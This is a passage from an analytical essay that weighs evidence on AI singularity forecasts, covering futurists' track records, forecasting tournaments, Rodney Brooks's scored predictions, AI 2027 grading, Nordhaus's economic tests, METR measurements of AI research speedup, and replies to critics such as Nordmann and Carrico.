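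Luu disagrees, and Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, notes that Luu counts futurists' record as evidence against present-day efforts to plan for the distant future. Luu and Karnofsky scored different people, so their reviews conflict less than they seem to. Karnofsky concedes that no clear benchmark separates a fine score from a bad one, so each reader must look at the predictions and judge how hard they were.

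These studies are a better starting point for assessing the flying car objection than a list of famous failures. They strongly support its complaint about overconfidence, but they support the idea that bold technical forecasts almost never come true only if Luu's strict grading is the right one. However, most of the items they count are single inventions, and a singularity would require much more to go right.

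### Twenty years away, and within a lifetime

Armstrong and Sotala checked 95 dated predictions of human-level AI against two old jokes about such forecasts, that the machines are always twenty years away and that they always arrive just in time to save the forecaster from death.

The first joke held up fairly well, since the most common prediction was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala originally reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, but AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* found clear differences between groups in an edited version of the data. People working on general AI were about as optimistic as futurists, and the pessimists were mostly outside both groups. Armstrong redid the analysis and still found a cluster at 10 to 25 years for everyone except those outsiders.

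A cluster like this fits James O'Sullivan's complaint that such dates suit the people who name them, and it is a reason to give the dates little weight. Some could still be right, because if AI ever arrives, the people who said "twenty years" about twenty years earlier will have been correct. For example, someone who said in 2010 that AI was 15 to 25 years away was predicting it for 2025 to 2035.

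The second joke is known as the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions*, the law is that people tend to predict AI near the end of their own expected lifetime. If so, older forecasters should give earlier dates, and the dates should cluster around each forecaster's expected year of death. Armstrong and Sotala found no such pattern.

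Their data concern the arrival of AI, however, whereas the physicist Richard Jones was suspicious of promises to halt ageing. By Luu's account, Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that life expectancy would become unlimited by about 2011, and in 2016 that this would happen by 2029, so the date moved back 18 years in 15 years. A reader of *Futurism's Track Record* complained that transhumanists keep naming years such as 2045, which many people alive today will reach without any life extension, and suggested 2245 as a more serious date. These cases give Jones's suspicion some support, but they are too few to establish a general rule.

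### The sceptics' turn

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting mostly political and economic events. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. One concerned AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

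One surprise like this proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. But the same people also underestimated AI on three benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%. On the Olympiad question alone, the ratio between the experts' probability and the superforecasters' was about 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this overstates the evidence because the results are far from independent, as faster progress in language models explains all of them. A fair figure is probably closer to 4 to 1.

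The superforecasters were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. The experts' forecasts were even less accurate on both. Someone who expected new technologies usually to disappoint would have predicted carbon capture well but underestimated AI.

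Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group did no better than assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Accuracy had no clear connection with how dangerous people thought AI was, so neither believers nor sceptics about catastrophe were shown to forecast better.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt found a similar pattern in forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. Machine learning researchers had corrected this by the second year, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Superforecasters usually start from the outside view, which works well for elections and wars but seems to have made them less accurate in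 a field that was changing unusually fast.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Few sceptics have made their views as easy to check as Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On January 1, 2018, he published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, many of them that something would happen no earlier than a certain year, and he grades them himself. In Brooks (2026), *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published that July, he marked seven more as settled, some of them early, which left 19 open.

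Predictions of this kind come true if nothing happens, but some of Brooks's were bold when he made them. People took offence when he said that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027. In 2025 their share was under 8.5%. He also said that fifty of the hundred largest American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, and that prediction looks likely to hold. Some of his errors were too optimistic. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026, but one of the two companies offering them stopped flying in 2024 to build new vehicles, and the other announced a two-year pause in January 2026.

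He also predicted that even Americans with enough money won't be able to simply buy a flying car before 2036, and that flying cars won't make up even 0.01% of the country's cars before 2042. He means only vehicles that can drive on roads, so air taxis would not count.

Brooks is less convincing when he judges his own near misses. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo was running driverless taxis in five cities by 2025. Brooks still claims credit for accuracy in such cases because Waymo's staff can send instructions to a car that gets stuck, which is not what companies had promised in 2018. The difference is real, but most passengers would say that the car drove itself. Kurzweil defends his misses in much the same way, and an outside panel would probably lower both men's scores.

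Brooks's record on AI software is mixed. He predicted that a conversational agent able to keep track of a long exchange would appear in laboratories no earlier than 2023 and in public use around 2025, which was close. He also expected the popular press to be reporting by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over. Deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, has since produced nearly every major advance in AI. His most accurate predictions are about machines that have to work in streets, homes and the air.

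### Claims about what AI could never do

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases, two of them from critics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in the 1960s that AI researchers were mistaking easy early successes for steady progress. He was largely right about the next few decades, while the researchers' forecasts were far too hopeful. But he had also stressed how badly computers played chess, and in 1967 a program beat him at it.

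The other critic was the philosopher John Searle, who argued in 1980 that a computer could follow rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding any Chinese. Nobody can score his argument as a forecast, because even perfect answers from a machine would not show whether he was right. Many sceptical remarks about AI can be read either as forecasts or as claims like Searle's. "It can't reason" is a forecast if it means that AI will fail at certain problems, and recent proofs in mathematics have shown Pinker's version of that forecast to be wrong. But no result could count against the remark if it means that AI will solve the problems without truly reasoning.

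Counting refuted claims of this sort is slightly unfair to sceptics, because a claim that AI will never do something can be proved wrong at any time but never proved right. The reverse is true of a believer's claim that AI will do it eventually. Predictions with dates can be proved either right or wrong, so those from Brooks and the tournament are better evidence than embarrassing quotations from either side.

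### Kokotajlo's scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that someone who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, and he was giving an impression rather than a score. The story was also wrong in places. It gave AI propaganda a large role, but the blog Second Thoughts quotes a member of the *AI 2027* team conceding that propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

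*AI 2027* contains many more numbers, and its authors have graded it twice. They measure progress as a percentage of the pace the scenario predicted. At a pace of 75%, something the scenario expects to take 12 months takes 16. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had AI scoring 85% on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion.

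By August 2026 the figure had risen to between 70 and 90%, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of this rise may come from their dropping older predictions, including the benchmarks for mid-2025 that AI had missed. An independent judge might also have chosen different measures. Still, the scenario, which many readers dismissed as science fiction in April 2025, has so far been roughly right about what AI can do, though it predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. Its most dramatic claims are about 2027 and later, so nobody can grade those yet.

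The authors have also moved their dates, later during 2025 and slightly earlier in 2026, as forecasters who respond to evidence should. Kurzweil, by contrast, has kept his date of 2045 for the singularity for more than twenty years.

Another believer's forecast has a similar record. *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) checks eight of the essay's main predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong and four not yet decided. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade away.

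### Ability and effect

George Wise's study of forecasts from 1890 to 1940 found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Recent evidence mostly supports this. At the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI work and expecting very powerful AI soon, answered a survey about the coming year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results. On a very hard mathematics benchmark, their median prediction was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their predictions were close on three other tests and 20 points too low on a fifth, which measures hacking skills.

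They did much worse on the two questions about society. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. In its August grading, *AI 2027*'s largest error was also about how much the public cares about AI. *AI 2027* also described the Chinese government merging its AI companies into one national effort, which its authors admit has not happened.

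So these believers expected too much public alarm and too little spending by customers. Pinker's argument that billions of people's decisions are unpredictable fits this pattern better than a rule that enthusiasts exaggerate. Epoch AI also offers a more practical explanation, that forecasters had years of test scores to extrapolate from but very little data on how AI was affecting the world.

Some older forecasts failed for the same reason even though the technology worked. Kay noted in 1998 that automated grocery shops were technically possible but that people didn't want them. Kurzweil predicted that most meetings and teaching would be remote by 2019. The technology was ready in time, but hardly anyone used it that way until the pandemic forced them to in 2020, and most went back to meeting in person when they could.

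People who follow AI closely have predicted its test results a year ahead quite well, and when they were wrong they were often too cautious. That record is a good reason to take seriously their view that AI will soon do most AI research, since this is largely a claim about ability. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting how quickly institutions, customers and voters will respond, so a forecast that society will be transformed within a year or two of superintelligence can be judged only on its arguments.

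## How fast technical ability changes the economy and daily life

Forecasts about society are hard to check in advance, but governments and pollsters already measure how much AI is changing the economy. Several years before ChatGPT, the Yale economist William Nordhaus worked out what official economic figures should look like if a singularity were coming.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defined the singularity as the point at which economic growth passes 20% a year. His first test, similar to John Quiggin's, was whether consumers spent a growing share of their money on the goods and services whose prices were falling fastest. Across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, he found a slight tendency for that share to shrink, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a strong shift toward those goods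 and services would not have meant a singularity, since overall growth would only have approached that of the fastest-growing industries.

Production works differently in Nordhaus's model, where businesses use labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. If one can easily replace the other (an elasticity of substitution above one), businesses use more machines as machines improve, and the owners of capital receive a growing share of income. With a constant workforce, the economy's growth rate equals capital's share of income multiplied by the growth rate of effective capital (its quantity adjusted for quality).

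Nordhaus simulated an economy in which capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth passes 20% when capital's share reaches about 80%. Effective capital must then be growing by 25% a year, because 80% of 25% is 20%. Ten of those 25 percentage points come from better machines and fifteen from building more of them, which faster growth makes affordable. After about 70 years, growth becomes extremely fast. Wages also rise rapidly, although workers' share of income falls towards zero.

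*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that the machines in Nordhaus's model never improve faster than 10% a year. His singularity therefore requires only machines that can replace people easily enough, not AI that improves AI. He proposed six tests of whether such replacement was happening in the United States.

| Test | What it would show | Result, with data to about 2015 |
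|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | A shortage of workers need not limit growth | Ambiguous: the elasticity is close to one |
| Productivity growth is rising | The acceleration has begun | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Machines are doing more of the work | Positive, but would reach 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Businesses are piling up effective capital | Negative: the ratio had slowly fallen since 1960 |
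| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Computing is taking over from other equipment | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Productivity is speeding up outside information technology | Official figures are missing improvements in computing | Negative |

Nordhaus's last test addresses an argument by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that statisticians were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus reasoned that if computers and software were improving faster than the figures showed, the industries that bought them would appear to get more and more output from the same inputs, but most of those industries did not.

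The two positive results are weak. Capital's share was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, and some economists attributed much of the rise to housing or errors in the data. Information capital's share grew mainly because of software and other intellectual property, while the share of computers had recently fallen.

These tests are good for detecting an acceleration that has already begun, but not for predicting one. Nordhaus expected plenty of warning, and his model allows for decades of it, but an intelligence explosion might come with very little. If AI became able to replace most workers in 2030, nobody could have predicted that from capital's share of income in 2015.

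In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), growth can run away to a singularity even if capital doesn't easily replace labour. Data helps businesses automate, and data and capital build each other up. Either alone would produce only finite growth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets Nordhaus's estimate of a century beside many models that predict explosive growth if AI lets capital replace labour. Nordhaus's own model also explodes under that condition, so they conflict less than it seems, but he found little sign that the economy was close to meeting it.

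Nobody seems to have repeated all six tests on newer data since Nordhaus's final version (2021). One of them, which tracks information capital's share of all capital, would probably look more positive now. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. This should raise the share, but the investment mainly shows what companies expect AI to earn.

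### What AI can do by itself

AI's abilities have grown much faster than Nordhaus's economic indicators. Williams thinks AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which others have independently verified, might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. Earlier in 2026, AI had also solved another of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, and found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software.

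METR measures more ordinary work by timing skilled people on many tasks, mostly in software, and then finding the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This length, called the system's time horizon, doubled about every seven months from 2019 and has doubled every three to four months since 2024. At the recent pace, it grows 8- to 16-fold each year. Epoch AI also found strong evidence that progress has sped up on three of the four measures of ability it examined, apparently because of models trained to reason step by step.

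A horizon of eight hours does not mean that AI can do a day's work in any job. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR times are more like new hires than experienced staff, who already know the project. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates time horizons from models' benchmark scores and compares them with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in the companies' own work. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in early September, the benchmarks implied 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate works out to about 12 minutes.

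If both horizons doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 20 months, because 33 is roughly five doublings. But Naam found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmarks implied, so the gap was widening. He also considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If more than a fifth of the requests at a company were impossible, even a perfect AI could never reach an 80% success rate. The true gap may therefore be smaller than 33-fold, but it is probably still large. If so, slow institutions aren't the only reason that AI has changed the economy less than its test scores suggest.

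In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematics problems because a computer marks the answers, but nobody can mark the choice of a research direction as easily.

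### How much AI speeds up AI research

Good's argument depends most on whether AI speeds up AI research. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

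The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down while METR was still studying his company. Amodei's appeal fits the social critics' view that people choose how fast AI advances, but it is also evidence that the choice is hard for one company to make.

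Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the pace of AI progress requires making researchers much more than twice as fast. If half of progress normally comes from more computing power for training and half from better algorithms, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

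Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling the pace with the same number of experiments therefore takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when people find them faster. Anthropic's employees informally estimate their own speedup at about twelve times.

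If this is right, making researchers ten times faster has only doubled progress, largely because experiments hold them back. This is the economists' bottleneck inside an AI company. More intelligence doesn't remove it quickly, because computing power depends on chips. The programmer geohot (2026) points out in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* that a chip takes three months to make, with hardly any human involvement. Still, progress has doubled, and METR found nothing that would clearly stop it from speeding up further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself.) Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which each speedup helps cause the next, gives superintelligence within a year.

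Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence for the doubling comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speedup from AI may be much smaller for less well-defined research.

This bears on the third premise of Good's argument, that the gains from AI research outpace the obstacles to further gains. Choosing what to investigate is part of research, and the AI tests that models designed for METR suggest that models are still bad at it. AI now seems to help researchers carry out ideas much faster, while people still supply most of the good ones. This can speed up progress considerably, but runaway progress would probably require AI to supply the ideas too.

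### Four years after ChatGPT

A quarter of American businesses now use AI, according to the Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg reports. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, while growth has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees. Six months ago, businesses expected the share to be about 22.7% by now, slightly below the actual figure. They now appear to expect 28.2% in another six months. (Lichtenberg writes "another 28.2%", but this is probably a forecast of total use, as the earlier one was.) At that pace, half of American businesses would use AI by late 2030.

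In a study that Gallup helped run, 28% of American employees said they use AI at least weekly (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*).

AI has spread much faster than electricity did. In 1899, seventeen years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and by 1919 they supplied about half. The internet spread at a pace closer to AI's. About one American adult in seven used it in 1995, and about half did in 2000. But the factory figures measure how much of the work electricity did, whereas the AI figures count anyone who uses it at all.

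A survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 comes closer to measuring AI's share of the work. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55% of workers do not use AI regularly. Only 9% say it saves them eight or more hours a week, but they account for more than half of all the hours saved. If they save ten hours a week on average, that is 0.9 hours per American worker. Since this is more than half of the total, the average saving across all workers is less than 1.8 hours, which is under 5% of a 40-hour week.

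A time saving of 4% over four years could add about one percentage point a year to productivity growth, as much as the entire growth rate that Nordhaus found for 2000–14, but only if people judged their savings correctly and used all the saved time for extra work. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort. Most seem to be doing the same job with some parts faster, much like the factory owners who replaced a steam engine but kept the old building.

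The survey also partly supports the social critics, because at least so far, AI has helped people who were already doing well the most. Savings from AI rise steeply with education, income and seniority, and men report them more often than women.

### Output, revenue and jobs

Output per worker is climbing fast in a few American industries that use a lot of AI, while their payrolls shrink, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). Such gains have a limited effect on national figures when the industries are a small part of the economy. If industries that make up 5% of the economy raised their productivity by 10% a year, they would add half a percentage point to national growth. In May, Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) described American GDP growth as average and noted that unemployment was below 5%. Employment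 and wages were rising even for radiologists, whom many people had expected AI to replace.

AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than any of this. Williams calls AI perhaps the fastest-growing industry in history, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualized revenue of $30.4 billion. It is hard to maintain that the whole business is hype when customers are paying this much for it.

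That sum equals about 0.1% of American GDP, though some of the customers are abroad. If it tripled every year, it would reach about 4.5% by the middle of 2029, roughly the largest share held by all information technology in the past four decades. If revenue does grow that fast, AI will by then have started to pass Quiggin's test, which is whether computing takes up a growing share of the economy.

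So far AI may have created more construction jobs than it is known to have eliminated in offices. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. It also estimated that building data centres had raised construction employment 319,000 above its usual trend. Lichtenberg warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the layoff count leaves out people companies never hired, and the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished. Layoffs attributed to AI reached a record 38,579 in May but fell to 1,265 in October.

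Goldman expects a larger effect later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, explains that companies have historically waited for recessions to lay off workers whom automation could replace. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, mentions sceptics who think bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. If they are right, social habits are slowing AI's effects, as the social critics would expect. But managers who keep staff because they like having a large department may lose those staff quickly in a recession.

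### Direction and speed

Williams points out that each of the believers' claims covers both the direction AI is heading and how fast and how far it will go. He thinks the sceptics' arguments show at most that AI will improve itself more slowly than believers expect, that superintelligence will be more uneven and less powerful, and that society will change more gradually. The sceptics with the best arguments don't dispute the direction. He finds none of the arguments conclusive, so he wants governments and the public to take seriously the possibility that the believers are right about speed too.

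The evidence from 2026 mostly fits this distinction. AI is doing more AI research, and more businesses and workers are using it, as believers predicted. But the length of the tasks AI can do is doubling every few months, while the share of businesses using it is rising by about six percentage points a year.

A forecast that gets only the direction of change right is not very useful. In 1962, a prediction that small aircraft would improve would have been correct, but it would not have helped anyone decide whether to expect a flying car. Speed is also a large part of what people mean by a singularity. If AI transformed society over forty years, legislators would have time to pass laws, workers to retrain, and voters to change their minds more than once. The change would be enormous, but it would not be as sudden as Vinge predicted.

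Still, a slow transformation would not vindicate anyone who expected little from AI. If annual growth rose from 2% to 4%, the economy would double in 18 years instead of 35. Economists would regard a lasting change of that size as extraordinary. It would also raise many of the questions believers have been asking about work, power and safety, but leave more time to answer them.

### Numbers to watch

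The two sides predict different things for the next few years. Results like these by 2030 would clearly favour one side, though any exact threshold is a matter of judgement.

| Measure | Latest figure | Would favour believers | Would favour critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at leading AI companies | About twice the earlier rate at Anthropic | Four times or more, and rising | Still about twice, or slower |
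| Length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | About 12 minutes at OpenAI | Weeks | A few hours |
| Designing new tests of AI | METR's staff found none of AI's designs useful | AI does it as well as experts | People still supply the useful ones |
| Growth in American output per worker | Fast in a few industries | Above 5% a year for several years | 1 to 3% a year |
| Capital's share of American income | About 40% in 2015 | Rising by several points a year | Rising by half a point a year or less |

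The measures of AI research could all change as the believers expect while productivity and capital's share of income stayed almost the same. That would support Good's premise about research, but the economists would still be right about everything outside the AI companies.

Investment and layoffs are less useful as evidence. Companies build data centres because they expect a boom, and they would do the same in a bubble. If layoffs jumped in the next recession, it would be hard to tell how many of them AI had caused.

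Believers' shortest forecasts can soon be tested. Cotra's naive extrapolation points to superintelligence by about November 2027, and Thompson reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60% chance that AI will be improving itself by 2028. If progress at Anthropic is still only about twice its old rate at the end of 2028, anyone who relied on those forecasts should move their dates considerably later.

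It is harder to set a date by which the critics' view could be tested, because a technology's effects can take a long time to appear, as electricity's large effect on productivity did. Five more years of ordinary growth would be strong evidence against a sudden transformation, but they would not show whether AI's effects will be small or are only delayed.

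## Whether the critics answer the arguments actually made

Better figures can't settle a dispute if the two sides are arguing about different claims. One way to check whether a critic answers Good's argument is to ask which premise the critic denies and why. The premises are that (1) machines can match human intelligence, (2) such machines can do AI research, (3) the gains from this research outpace the obstacles to further gains, and (4) the result changes the world quickly. John Quiggin does answer the argument, since he doubts premise 4 and names a measurement that could prove him wrong.

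A critic can think the singularity very unlikely without singling out one premise. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen could take seriously a sceptic who gave artificial intelligence a 20% chance, but not one who gave it 1%, because he thought so low a figure would require an insight into human thought that nobody has. But moderate doubts about each premise can combine to give a figure that low. If each of the four premises has a 32% chance, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 1%. A very low estimate for the singularity is therefore not overconfident in itself, as long as the sceptic has some reason to doubt each premise.

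### Nordmann's grandmother

Alfred Nordmann compares his grandmother's life with his own to argue that progress has slowed. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, aeroplanes, nuclear power, computers and antibiotics. In 1924 she was one of the first people in her neighbourhood to own a car. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, saw computers spread, the birth-control pill change the culture, and men walk on the moon "with little to come of it".

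The mortality figure is Nordmann's best evidence, but a fall that large could not have been repeated. Suppose 200 in every 1,000 children die young, and medicine cuts that rate by 80%. That saves 160 children. Cutting the rate by another 80% saves only 32. Medicine has improved by the same factor both times, but families notice the first improvement far more. So Nordmann could be right about how much technology changed people's lives and still be wrong about how fast it was improving.

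Nordmann's readers disputed his comparison. One pointed out that the illustration with the article showed a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer. Another, TomC, at first shared Nordmann's impression but changed his mind while listing developments since about 1957. His list includes microprocessors, container shipping and MRI scans, but also white dental fillings, Blu-ray discs and role-playing games. Anyone can make such a list longer by counting smaller things, so its length doesn't prove much. Nordmann's grandmother probably did see more change outside computing.

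Nordmann also discussed charts in which productivity rises slowly for thousands of years and then shoots up around 1750. He attributed the jump to capitalism, which creates new markets and divides labour more finely, neither of which he counted as technological progress. This is a good reason not to infer accelerating technology from a chart of output, but it doesn't affect Robin Hanson's growth modes, which are about output itself.

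Foresight Institute's *What Singularity?*, a reply from an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, concedes most of this. Its writer thought that a television family of the 1950s lived about as comfortably as people do now and, like J. Storrs Hall, blamed this on opposition to visible technologies such as nuclear power. The writer argued that computing and basic science had met less resistance and advanced rapidly, leaving a stock of unused knowledge. If another country, perhaps China, took up that knowledge with enough enthusiasm, the writer thought, huge advances could come almost overnight. The evidence for this is thin. One of the three scientific advances that the writer says Nordmann lived through, a workable theory of quantum electrodynamics, dates from the late 1940s, before Nordmann was born.

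The Foresight Institute's writer never mentions AI that improves AI. Nordmann mentions near the start that believers expect machines to become conscious and then perfect themselves, but he doesn't return to it. TomC noticed the gap and wrote that a history of accelerating technology is "only supporting evidence, not a necessary condition", and that the real question was whether people could create a self-improving AI. He was right about Good's argument, and Nordmann denies none of its four premises in his essay. Kurzweil does rely on past acceleration, so the essay is a fair challenge to him.

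Two other sceptics were more careful about what they denied. Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, acknowledges that Kurzweil isn't naive enough to extend his curves for ever. Aaronson rejects steady progress on social grounds, because he sees human achievements so far as "a few fragile and improbable victories" over malice, stupidity and greed. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, quoted in Nielsen Hayden's *Awaiting the owl* (2010), argued that the singularity has already happened, that it was the Industrial Revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. Shalizi's history is much like Nordmann's, but Shalizi grants that technology can grow unpredictably and transform human life. If it has done so once, another such change is, if anything, easier to believe in.

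### Carrico and the superlative

Dale Carrico, who trained in rhetoric, objects to what he calls superlative talk about technology. In *Still More on Superlativity*, Carrico (2007) defines this as talk that treats technology as acting by itself and gives it "a kind of sublime significance", so that it meets needs people used to bring to religion. He excludes predictions of big changes, which few people would dispute. He argues that superlative outcomes can never happen because they aim at something transcendental. But this follows from his definition and doesn't show whether a particular machine would work. For example, a program that does AI research is not transcendental, even if its admirers feel that it is.

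Nick Tarleton, whose comment had prompted the post, agreed that believers who ignore social factors entirely are shortsighted. But he asked how likely it was that a small group with modest resources could build AI, or machinery that assembles goods molecule by molecule, and gain a large advantage over everyone else. If one could, he reasoned, wider social forces would matter less. Carrico said he decisively disagreed that fringe groups could bring about such outcomes alone. This answered Tarleton's question, and the companies that lead AI in 2026 are large and well funded, which supports Carrico's view, but his answer doesn't address what those companies can do.

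The most careful reply came that autumn from a pseudonymous commenter, "Utilitarian", who made ten numbered points under a post called "Superlative Summary". Utilitarian agreed with Carrico that immortality and an economy without scarcity were radically unlikely, that some AI developers had been making extreme claims for years, and that libertarian dogma was common among transhumanists. Utilitarian also conceded that enthusiasts for molecular nanotechnology gave too little weight to politics, but suspected the complaint was partly that they didn't share Carrico's attachment to democracy.

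Utilitarian did not concede the point on AI, writing that a period of rapid feedback in which AI improves itself "just doesn't seem transcendental to me". On religion, Utilitarian observed that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar reasons, so we can't tell from their motives which works. Utilitarian also couldn't tell how likely Carrico thought superintelligence was within 25, 50 or 1,000 years.

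Carrico replied that he would not discuss feasibility or dates until believers persuaded him that they knew what "intelligent" meant. In the same reply, he said that two routes to advanced AI, one of which was building it on purpose, had probabilities so close to zero that comparing them was pointless. If "intelligent" is too unclear for anyone to discuss feasibility, it is also too unclear for him to put the probability near zero. He therefore denied premise 1 without giving a reason that anyone could examine.

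One of Carrico's allies in the thread did offer some evidence, a 2004 post to an AI mailing list in which a member said he had almost destroyed the world the previous Christmas by trying to code an AI. Nobody on the list seemed to find this outrageous. Utilitarian agreed that the chance of an amateur destroying the world this way was close to zero. The story is a good reason to distrust the list's judgment of what was possible, but it has little to do with what a large laboratory could achieve.

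Carrico was interested in how talk of superintelligence affects people now. He thought it made technological change look simpler than it is and encouraged people to leave decisions to an elite. He may be right about these effects, and he can study them without having an opinion on whether the machines will work.

### Stross and the serving hand

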